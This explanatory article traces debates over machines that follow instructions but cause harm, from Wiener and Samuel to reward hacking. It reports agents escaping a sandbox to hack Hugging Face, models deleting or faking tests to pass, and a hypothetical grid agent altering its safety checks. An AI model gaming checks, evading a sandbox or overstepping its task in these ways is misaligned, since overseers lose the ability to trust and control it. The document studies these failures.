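# The first public debates over human control of machines that follow their instructions and cause harm

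## How a machine can follow its instructions and still do harm

The public debate over whether people can keep control of the machines they build dates to 1959, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener began warning that a machine may follow its instructions and still produce a result nobody wanted. Participants since then fall roughly into three camps. Some think humans could lose control of such machines and want development to slow down or stop. Others attribute the harm to ordinary faults that engineers can find and fix. Still others blame the companies that decide what the machines are for.

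The best-known recent case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was not part of the task. Headlines said that AI had "gone rogue". Understanding this case and the older ones requires a few terms, which are easiest to explain using the example of a cleaning robot.

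### The robot that collects 480 cups of dirt

In a hypothetical example, an owner wants a robot to clean a room with ten cups of dirt on the floor. Cleanliness is hard to measure but dirt is easy to weigh, so the owner gives the robot one point for every cup it collects. The robot can pick up one cup a minute, so it cleans the room in ten minutes and earns 10 points, with no more left to earn.

Now suppose the robot tips the ten cups back onto the floor and starts again. It can do 48 rounds in an eight-hour day (ignoring the time spent tipping), which earns it 480 points. It has followed its instruction but defeated the purpose, since the floor was dirty all day. A human cleaner would call this absurd because they know why people want dirt picked up, but the robot's points are only a count of how much it picks up.

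An early version of this example appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), for decades a standard textbook of the field. Russell and Norvig describe an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning so that it can clean it up, and they draw the lesson that "you often get what you ask for". The eight-hour shift and the dumping come from a later edition.

The bad robot would be hard to detect. For the first ten minutes it does exactly what the good robot does, so a ten-minute trial would not distinguish them. And if the bad robot leaves the dirt in its bin after the last round, the owner returns at closing time to a spotless floor and a record score.

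A system's *objective* is the measurable thing that people build or train it to achieve, such as a score, a sales rate or the time users spend in an app. Here it is the number of cups collected. That number is also a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for what people want because the real aim is hard to measure. Proxies mostly work, which is why people use them, but when a system pursues one intensely, the proxy can stop tracking the real aim. Economists call this Goodhart's law. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot will normally use more bleach when it cleans more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

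A machine can also do harm because its objective leaves something out. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could still damage the electrical sockets, the walls, or anything else the designer didn't think to list.

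The later edition of the textbook recommends rewarding the clean floor itself. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* proposes a point for each clean square at each time step, and advises designers to measure what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. At one point per minute of clean floor, the good robot earns 470 points and the tipping robot earns none.

That works, on paper. But something has to check the floor, and suppose that the something is the robot's own camera. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot with a reward for seeing no mess might simply close its eyes. In this room, a covered lens is worth ten points more than honest work:

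| What the robot does all day | One point per cup collected | One point per minute of clean floor | One point per minute in which the camera shows no dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room once, then stops | 10 | 470 | 470 |
| Collects the dirt, tips it out, collects it again | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers its camera and does nothing else | 0 | 0 | 480 |

The owner wants the middle column of points and can't install it, because no device reads off "clean floor" without some sensor or some person in between. (She could add a second camera, or look in at lunchtime. A good deal of the later argument is about whether measures like these are enough.)

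### How training finds the loophole

The robot can learn to tip over its bin without being programmed to. Many AI systems learn partly through *reinforcement learning*, training in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward. Early in training, the robot's moves are close to random, and in most attempts it picks up a few cups. In one attempt it knocks over its own bin by chance, picks up the spill, and ends with 13 points, when cleaning the whole room without a spill would have earned 10. The training procedure then makes the moves that led to 13 points a little more likely. The robot spills the bin more often and scores higher, and after enough attempts it tips the bin routinely.

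That story requires no malice, and the learning procedure worked properly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) likewise blames a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. People do it too, as when a student copies the homework instead of learning the material. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples from artificial systems, including a boat in a video game that circled for bonus points and never finished the race. In another, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

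*Reward hacking* is a form of specification gaming in which a system trained with rewards gets them without doing the intended task. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

Training with rewards may make models more likely to exploit loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave the same tasks to two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of which, R1-Zero, had gone through reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, R1-Zero exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases and the other model in 0.6%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence of a link, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive. The weaker word seems right for one pair of models from one company, though a more than twentyfold difference is hard to dismiss.

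Such cases are hard to count because a system may also fail through ordinary error. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one test, a model playing a customer service agent is told to end each conversation by sending the customer a link for rating the service. Some of the simulated customers are friendly and others are furious, so the model can protect its ratings by leaving out the link for the furious ones. Because it might also leave out the link by mistake, the researchers subtract the rate at which it does so with friendly customers. If a model omitted the link in 5% of friendly conversations and 30% of furious ones, they would count 25 percentage points as gaming.

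An AI system can do more harm when it can act as well as answer questions. For example, it could delete an exam as well as give a wrong answer in it. Textbooks define an *agent* as anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, a definition so broad that *Intelligent Agents* acknowledges a pocket calculator might qualify. The word now means an AI system that takes actions on computers over many steps, such as running commands and editing files.

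### Five things behind the words "rogue AI"

The press calls nearly all of these incidents "rogue AI". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the July break-in a "rogue AI incident". In *Rogue AI* (2026), the consultant Leon Furze collected other stories from the same season, in which somebody's AI assistant bumped an Australian off a gym waitlist and a swarm of agents took 2,500 personnel records from a government. He thinks none of them involved a rogue AI, and that this is the reason to worry.

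Others object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says the word makes for good headlines and hides the issues that matter. Anika Collier Navaroli's October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, quoted the Associated Press's warning to journalists: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The agency prefers that reporters explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect.

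Cases described as machines following their instructions and causing harm should be separated into five kinds: literal obedience to a bad objective, specification gaming by a system that could tell the behaviour was unwanted, behaviour copied from users, deliberate misuse by people, and fiction reported as fact. A few simple questions are enough to sort most cases.

*Fiction reported as fact* covers thought experiments, invented anecdotes and film plots that reach readers as news. If testers invent a company and a real model does something alarming in that staged test, the model's output is real but the company isn't. A news story about the test counts as fiction if it claims the company had real victims, but not if it makes clear which parts were real.

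Harm that a person wanted is *deliberate misuse by people*, with the machine as the tool. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates malicious use from malfunction, which it defines as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. The tipping robot malfunctioned by that definition, though no part of it broke. The theft of the personnel records counts as misuse only if somebody aimed the swarm at that government.

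A system can do harm through *behaviour copied from users*. A chatbot that keeps learning from its conversations will produce insults if enough people send it insults. When users do this on purpose, it is harder to distinguish from misuse. One way to tell the two apart is by who gets hurt afterwards. A misused system carries out its user's request, whereas a system that has copied abuse will repeat it to strangers who didn't ask for it.

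In the remaining cases, the system pursued its objective and the result was bad. These cases differ in what information the system had. If none of it marked the result as unwanted, the case is *literal obedience to a bad objective*. The tipping robot is an example, since it has a points counter but nothing that represents an owner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a gap between "what we say" and "what we mean", and gives social media feeds as a large-scale example, in which the company asks for engagement and gets it, along with misinformation and radicalised users. How much of that damage the feeds cause is disputed, but the case has the same structure as the robot's.

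Specification gaming is a different matter when the system could tell it was unwanted. Current models write out intermediate reasoning as they work, and anyone with access can check whether that text, or the instructions the model received, showed that the action was outside the task. Saying that a system "could tell" therefore need not involve the mind-reading that the Associated Press warns against.

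The evidence varies in strength. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, after 15 turns of failing to set up a server, deleted the script meant to test its work. In another task, the smaller GPT-5 Mini could not build a piece of database software, so it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected replies. Both cases resemble that of the covered camera. They show that the models' actions took account of the test, but by themselves they don't show that anything in the models' reasoning marked the trick as forbidden.

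Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's note that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope". The agent then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it anyway, and it carried on. Some other agents in the same test refused to take part, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Their refusals may be better evidence that the agents had the information they needed to stop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* classifies the episode as reward hacking, which it calls a common problem in training and evaluations.

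Classifying what the agents did does not settle who is to blame. As Furze notes, OpenAI's staff had relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards for the test, and that was a human decision.

### Noticing, correcting, stopping

*Human control* is the ability of people to notice what a system is doing, correct it, and stop it before it does serious harm. The owner of the cleaning robot can switch it off or rewrite the points whenever she likes, but she can't see what it is doing until she opens the door, and by then she has lost a day's electricity.

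In July 2026, OpenAI also did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face while they were doing it, Fortune reports. The company was relying on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that should keep a system's actions away from the outside world, but the isolation failed. About 1,200 agents took part, by Axios's count, and none alerted a human.

OpenAI found out and investigated, so this was not full *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system whose actions they reject. (Bengio and colleagues add that there is no clear path to regaining control.) A *warning shot* is a limited incident taken as evidence that a much worse one is possible. Whether this was one depends on two questions, which people in this debate have disagreed about for more than sixty years.

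In 2016, Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes, such as sensors that show only part of the world. They rejected the view that each bad objective is one designer's mistake and that better designers would solve the problem. They also expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

The other question is whether people can correct such results in time. Amodei and colleagues thought that developers could often do so by trial and error for the simple systems of 2016. They were less confident about agents that run for long periods, because an agent that has found an easy source of reward will tend to keep using it.

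## Wiener and Samuel: the first public dispute, 1959 to 1964

The first dispute was between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, who agreed on most of the facts. Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to beat him at checkers. Wiener took such programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control, a view Samuel considered close to a belief in magic.

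### Butler's letter and the essay nobody printed

People feared losing control of machines before computers existed. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines, bred by people, were evolving far faster than animals ever had, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, though he may not have meant this seriously. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

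In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the article at the centre of the dispute, Wiener argued that computers had made it wrong to dismiss Butler on the grounds that a machine can't think and so can't rule anybody. He wrote that the machines of Butler's day involved "only power", whereas the new ones had some capacity for thinking and communication.

Wiener had nearly made his case to a large audience a decade earlier. In 1949 The New York Times invited him to describe the coming machine age. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) explains why the paper never published the article. The Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for another. After Wiener wrote one, the Sunday department asked for the first draft back so that it could combine the two. By then he was travelling in Mexico and the draft was in his office at MIT, so he dropped the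 project. The surviving version, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), stayed in the MIT archives until a scholar found it in December 2012.

The excerpts that Markoff published contain two warnings. One is that machines will do what we ask, even when we should have asked for something else. The other is that any independence we give a machine is a degree of "possible defiance of our wishes". Wiener went on warning about both obedience and disobedience, often on the same page, which caused much of the later confusion.

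In between, Wiener was calmer. In drafts of a comment on Wiener's 1952 paper, Samuel (1981) quoted him as saying that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. This was also Samuel's view. He attributed Wiener's calm to a belief that computers would always be severely limited. By the end of the decade a computer had learned to beat its programmer, which probably helped change Wiener's mind.

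Wiener's warnings reached the newspapers in the spring of 1959. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) cites a New York Times report of 17 May headlined "Mankind Warned of Machine Peril". On 27 December, Wiener lectured at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. In January 1960, Time magazine ran a story on the subject titled "Revolt of the Machines". The association's journal, Science, published an adapted version of the lecture on 6 May 1960.

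### How a program came to beat its programmer

Wiener began by rejecting an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that a machine stays under human control and its makers can step in at any time. His main evidence came from machines that played checkers.

No computer can play checkers by looking at every possibility. Gilbert Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), a feature in Fortune, puts the number of choices in a game at 10 to the 40th power. A checkers program therefore scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, explains the scoring with three features of a position: how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move, and how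 many pieces there are. The programmer gives each feature a weight, such as 9, 4 and 4.

A learning program also changes the weights. After a run of games it goes back over its record and looks for weights that would have favoured the positions typical of games it won. Suppose it arrives at 10, 3 and 2. The change looks small, but it can reverse a decision (the weights here are Wiener's, while the two moves are imaginary):

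| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score with weights 9, 4, 4 | Score with weights 10, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard two threatened pieces | 1 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 17 |
| Advance to the centre | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |

At first the program guards its pieces, but after learning it leaves them unguarded and advances. Nobody instructed it to do this. An opponent who had been winning by threatening its pieces would find that the tactic no longer worked.

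According to Wiener, checkers programs became clearly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and so escaped the programmer's "completely effective control". That phrase overstates the loss of control, because Samuel could switch the computer off whenever he liked and it only ever made legal moves. The example does support the smaller claim that a programmer can know the goal and the learning procedure and still not know what the machine will do next, and Wiener's argument depends only on that claim.

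Accounts differ on how badly Samuel lost. Wiener reported in *God and Golem* that the machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel, who was no expert, came out ahead again after some instruction and practice. Burck wrote of Samuel in October 1964 that the machine "now consistently beats him".

### Why criticism can come too late

Wiener thought the brain was far better than any machine at the higher kinds of reasoning, and expected it to keep some advantage for a long time. But a machine can outdo people at a task through speed and precision alone. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but worried that they would understand it too late. If it takes a month to understand what a machine does in a minute, he wrote, human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver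 who reacts only after his car has hit the wall.

Even a working off switch is not enough by itself, because the owner of a fast machine may have no information about when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles may be sound but he no longer gets signals from them about where his limbs are. The patient cannot stand up because he can't tell that he is falling.

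This led Wiener to his best-known conclusion, that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and its actions are irrevocable, we had better make sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". When people can watch a machine and stop it in time, they can replace a badly chosen purpose with only some trouble, but otherwise they have to choose correctly before they start.

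### A million bottles

Wiener illustrated the point with a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum productivity. He gave no figures, but if the factory made 10,000 bottles a day and customers bought 4,000, the warehouse would gain 6,000 a day. If the owner found out after 180 days, he would have 1.08 million unsold bottles and would need another 270 days to sell them, even with the factory shut. If he had checked after one week, the surplus would have been 42,000 bottles, or about ten days' sales.

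No part of the factory broke down, and the owner could have stopped it on any of those 180 days. The machine counted the bottles made but not the bottles sold. It followed a bad objective literally, like the cleaning robot that tips out its bin.

The factory is a poor example of a machine too fast for its owner, though, because a million bottles accumulate slowly and in plain view, and the owner could have noticed them by visiting his warehouse. To support his claim about speed, Wiener needed a case in which even an attentive person would be too late, and nuclear missiles were a familiar one in 1960. Hong describes how missiles had changed the decision to start a nuclear war. A president who sent bombers had two or three hours to call them back, but he had only a few minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, and nobody could recall them afterward.

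Wiener thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. Suppose the game's rules award one point for each enemy missile site destroyed and deduct nothing for cities lost at home. A strategy that destroys 90 sites and loses every city would then beat one that keeps the peace by 90 points to zero. Wiener warned that if the rules of victory differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may well win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

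(Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past scares about technology, quotes that line as if it came from the unpublished 1949 essay. It comes from the 1960 article, as does the bottle factory.)

### The fables and the slave

Wiener thought people could learn more about this subject from folk tales than from sociology. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. His master comes home just in time to save him. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

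In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father gets the exact sum he asked for, but he had not thought to specify that his son should stay alive. He wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to make it go away.

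Wiener's other tale is about the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie. He listed it among stories about magic that takes people too literally, but it doesn't belong there, because this genie has vowed to kill whoever frees it and no better wording of a wish would have helped the fisherman.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Slaveholders, he wrote, want slaves who are obedient and also intelligent enough to be useful, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines improve. Readers already knew the idea of a machine revolt. The word "robot" had reached English in 1922 with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which, as Nemenyi (2023) recounts, a race of artificial humans turns against its creators.

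The comparison with a Greek slave is the least developed part of Wiener's article. A slave had a life and interests of his own before anyone bought him, so he might have reason to work against his master. Wiener never explained where a machine would get such interests, though later writers on loss of control have tried to. His bottle factory example does not need that explanation, because the machine in it does harm while being perfectly obedient.

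### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in Science on 16 September 1960, under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. Science also printed contributions on the subject that year from Roger MacGowan and from Mortimer Taube, who soon afterwards published a book attacking the idea of thinking machines. But Samuel had written the checkers program that was Wiener's best example, and he disagreed with Wiener about what it showed.

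Samuel conceded more than his title suggests. He agreed that machines exceed some of their designers' limits: a car goes faster than its designer can run, and cars are dangerous. He also agreed that people should put the right purpose into a machine. Someone who wants the house at 70 degrees in the morning, he wrote, should set the thermostat to 70 and not to 32, but can then go to sleep without worrying that the furnace will come to prefer 32. A computer works faster than we do and a thermostat works while we sleep, but Samuel saw no difference in principle between the two.

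Samuel rejected the idea that a machine could have aims of its own. In the central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's version of the same sentence also includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

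Samuel argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from the programmer's by following the programmer's rules. In his checkers program, the aim of winning was Samuel's. The weights of 10, 3 and 2 in the example above would be subsidiary, because he did not choose them but they follow from that aim and the learning rule he wrote. So Samuel could accept that his program played in ways he had not thought of and still deny that it had escaped his control.

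Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do. He evidently expected readers to reject both. Some of his colleagues accepted the second. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, told Burck that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes and experience program people. On that view, a machine may have aims even if somebody else put them there, just as a child may.

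Losing to his own program did not trouble Samuel either. As Burck reported in 1964, he thought it won through memory, accuracy and speed, completing in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He expected future programs to modify their own rules, to change how they modify them, and even to design more powerful machines. He argued that none of this would give them a will, because somebody would first have to show a machine how to do each of these things. People would need to understand more and more to do that, so they would stay in control.

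He allowed for one exception, that people might someday copy the brain closely enough to make a machine that acted independently. He considered this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents for each brain cell and one cent for each connection. But Burck's own figures, 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, give $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections, so his estimate is too high by a factor of nearly 100 million. The real obstacle, which Samuel also mentioned, was that nobody knew how the brain's connections worked.

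### Where they disagreed and where they missed each other

Wiener and Samuel were mostly addressing different questions when they argued about whether a machine has a will. Neither the bottle factory nor the war machine that plays for points has one. A factory owner could accept everything Samuel wrote about genies and still go bankrupt by making too many bottles. If anything, Samuel's premise makes the problem worse, because a machine that has only the intentions its owner gave it cannot detect that the owner left something out. But Wiener had invited this reply by bringing the genie, the slave and Samuel Butler into the discussion.

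The dispute over Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is partly about words. In *God and Golem*, Wiener agreed that, in one sense, the designer has built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But it doesn't follow that the designer foresaw all of its new habits. If he had, Wiener argued, he would have had no difficulty beating it.

That last inference is too hasty, because a person can know exactly how a pocket calculator multiplies and still lose to it every time. Samuel's defeats might show only that the computer was fast. But Wiener is right that writing the rules is different from knowing what they will lead to, and Samuel concedes this in his phrase about subsidiary intentions.

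Wiener and Samuel disagreed about control. Samuel held that people's ability to control machines would grow with their understanding, and that they needed this understanding to build the machines at all. Wiener held that the understanding can come too late to be useful. Samuel's own checkers program is evidence against his view. He was a mediocre player, but he built a program that played better than he did. He understood how to make a machine improve, and this did not require him to understand checkers as well as the improved machine played it. Wiener had argued more generally in his article that such programming techniques leave the designer without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

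Samuel's best argument is the thermostat. Temperature is almost exactly what the sleeper wants to control, and if he sets it too low, he wakes up cold and corrects it. In a war game, the programmed goal is not so close to what people want, and a mistake can't be corrected so easily. Wiener and Samuel agreed that a machine must be given the right purpose, but disagreed about how hard it is to state one and how much harm a mistake does. Samuel was thinking of the machines that existed in 1960, and he was right about them, because they controlled little and their operators could easily stop them.

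### How the press took sides

Around 1950, years before the dispute, Time magazine reported that many of Wiener's colleagues thought him a great mathematician but accused him of sensationalism. His admirers answered that such bickering was normal in a lively science.

Newspapers ran both sides of the dispute, usually on separate days. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces clippings with the headlines "Machines That Think Held Evil" and, from 1960, "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Pessimists Archive notes that reporters presented Wiener as a new and better educated Butler, and that a reply from an IBM man made him look like a scientist of conscience facing a corporation. IBM sold computers and had reason to want the public calm, but that has no bearing on whether Samuel's argument was sound. The headlines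 were about machines taking over, the part of Wiener's case that Samuel could answer most easily, rather than about problems like a factory making too many bottles.

By 1961 the subject was familiar enough to joke about. In January, Harper's printed Felicia Lamport's poem "A Sigh for Cybernetics", in which thinking machines outwit their masters until scientists fear "they'll make mincemeat of Wieners" (quoted in Hong). That spring, Life magazine ran a long, more serious feature called "The Machines Are Taking Over", which Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* summarises. The feature was mainly about work and warned that computers would soon make middle managers obsolete.

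### Wiener's last interview and Fortune's verdict

In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers might one day get the upper hand over people. In the interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he replied that they might if people weren't realistic, and said the danger was "intellectual laziness". He thought people worshipped gadgets and wanted to leave their decisions to machines out of laziness or cowardice. If man turned out not to be smarter than the machine, he said, the machine would not be assassinating us: "That will be suicide." He guessed that people were using computers intelligently in 10% of cases.

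When asked about the bomb, Wiener repeated his 1960 argument in plainer words. He said that soldiers have always trained on war games, and that a machine can too if it has a formal criterion for winning. But if that criterion is only a formalised version of what people want, the computer can "win the war technically and destroy everything". He added that nobody is an expert on nuclear war, because nobody has experience of it. He wanted leaders to use computers to work out what would happen if they pushed the button in various circumstances, and when not to push it.

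Wiener did not ask for a halt to building computers. He told U.S. News & World Report that nobody can unlearn how to build them, but people can decide not to use what they have built, as they have sometimes done with weapons. The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, about stopping. Fano compared it to keeping a river from the sea. People can build dams and control the flow, he said, but anyone who tries to stop it will drown. He also said the computer was no more at fault than a knife is. Wiener would have agreed with most of this, since by then he was blaming people too.

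*God and Golem* appeared the same year. Much of it concerns religion, including whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job. The book also makes Wiener's argument more general. Wiener observed that a learning machine can take over any activity that has a clear and objective test of success, such as checkers. The croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* has no such test, because the mallets are flamingos and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so no machine could learn to win it. War and business fall somewhere in between, and he suspected that people were already turning them into games with definite rules so that machines could play them. The owner of the bottle factory merely chose a bad measure of success. War adds a further danger, because the machine needs a measure even though there may be no good one.

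In the book, Wiener also replies to those who hoped that machines would relieve them of thinking. In the passage that Nemenyi quotes, he says the future will not be "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. Wiener died of a heart attack in March 1964, a month after the interview came out, according to Ironic Sans' *Norbert Wiener's Magazines*.

In October, Fortune reviewed the whole question and mostly sided with Samuel. Burck presented him as a moderate between sceptics and enthusiasts. The enthusiasts made bolder predictions about machines than Wiener ever did. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by that prediction with three years left. It took until 1997. Wiener had only passed on his friends' guess that machines would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years.

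Burck also took up a newer warning from the engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, who had written in Science about the misuse of computers. In one of their examples, a computer works out the best route for a highway from physical factors, and the planners may then forget that nobody told it to avoid making the landscape ugly. Johnson and Kobler feared that people would use the machine's neat answers to escape responsibility for decisions, a charge that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pressed much further in the 1970s. They also worried that military computers would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge.

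Burck called these warnings one-sided because they rested on supposition and assumed that people would take the worst possible course, but he granted that they had a point. He replied that the warnings themselves showed that people were likely to heed them, which is a hopeful but weak argument. His better reply was that most computers belonged to businesses, and a company that handed its judgment to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors. This is a fair answer to the bottle factory example. The careless owner would go bankrupt, other owners would hear about it, and within a few years the people making bottles would be those who keep track of their sales. The reply doesn't work for the war game, where the first bad mistake could leave no competitors to learn from it.

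In the drafts of March 1981, written after Wiener's death, Samuel said that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. He also complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings". That is a fair description of the headlines but an odd charge against Wiener himself, who had told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that if people left everything to the machine, they would have only themselves to thank for the trouble.

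## The view that control can be lost and development should slow or stop

Wiener never explained why an obedient machine would work against its owner. Later writers have offered an explanation that doesn't require the machine to have a will. Their argument has four premises:

1. Any objective that people can write down leaves out some things they care about.
2. A system that pursues the objective powerfully enough may push those things to extremes.
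3. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any objective.
4. People may therefore notice the harm too late to correct it, or the system may resist correction.

People who accept all four points conclude that companies should slow or stop building more capable systems until someone knows how to keep control of them. Wiener had already argued that purposes are hard to state and that correction can come too late, so the main addition is the point about staying in operation.

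### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In an example from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, an owner asks a household robot for a high-protein dinner. There is no meat in the house, so the robot cooks the cat. The owner could have told it to spare the cat, but only if she had foreseen the danger.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook with the dirt-dumping robot, gave the best-known account of why omissions from an objective matter. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes him as naming the ability to make high-quality decisions as the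 main concern and dismissing "spooky emergent consciousness".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens. One of their examples is a social media feed whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. With invented starting figures, and assuming that no number can fall below zero, the feed might develop like this:

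| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score the system maximises | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The feed improves at first, so a designer who checked it midway would be pleased, but its true value then falls while the score keeps rising. The system can raise the score by sacrificing diversity or well-being as long as any is left, so it stops only when both reach their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that everything left out of the objective ends up at its minimum if the process converges and all the things people care about compete for the same limited resources.

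This doesn't prove that people end up worse off than they started. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the minimum may not be very low. If the feed had started with 3 points for each thing, or 12 in total, it would have improved to 14.1. Neth proposes a better condition. At least one neglected thing must now be above its minimum, and the current world must be better than any possible world in which that thing is at its minimum. If the neglected thing is breathable air, most people would agree that the condition holds. But the result still concerns the long run, and it doesn't indicate how long that is.

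*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that maximising one variable probably drives others to extremes, but that this is less obvious when a system only has to reach an ordinary value. As its title suggests, keeping a number steady can be dangerous too. A factory that must make exactly 1,000 widgets every day, whatever happens, could always make a missed day a little less likely by stockpiling more fuel and parts. Still, a factory has much less reason to go to extremes if it has a target it can simply reach than if it must make as many widgets as possible.

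In the newest formal version of the argument, the danger comes from a system's competence. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that a robot taking random actions will probably just fall over. Their example of a dangerous system is a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes reduce outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

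Marklund and colleagues grant that most known reward hacking is harmless and that designers can usually patch a loophole once they find it, but they claim there are too many loopholes to exclude in advance. They estimate how much designers would have to specify by multiplying roughly the amount of information needed to pick out a single safe outcome by the number of safe outcomes designers must list as fallbacks. For the coding agent, the first might be terabytes. The second could be millions or billions, since any given safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable.

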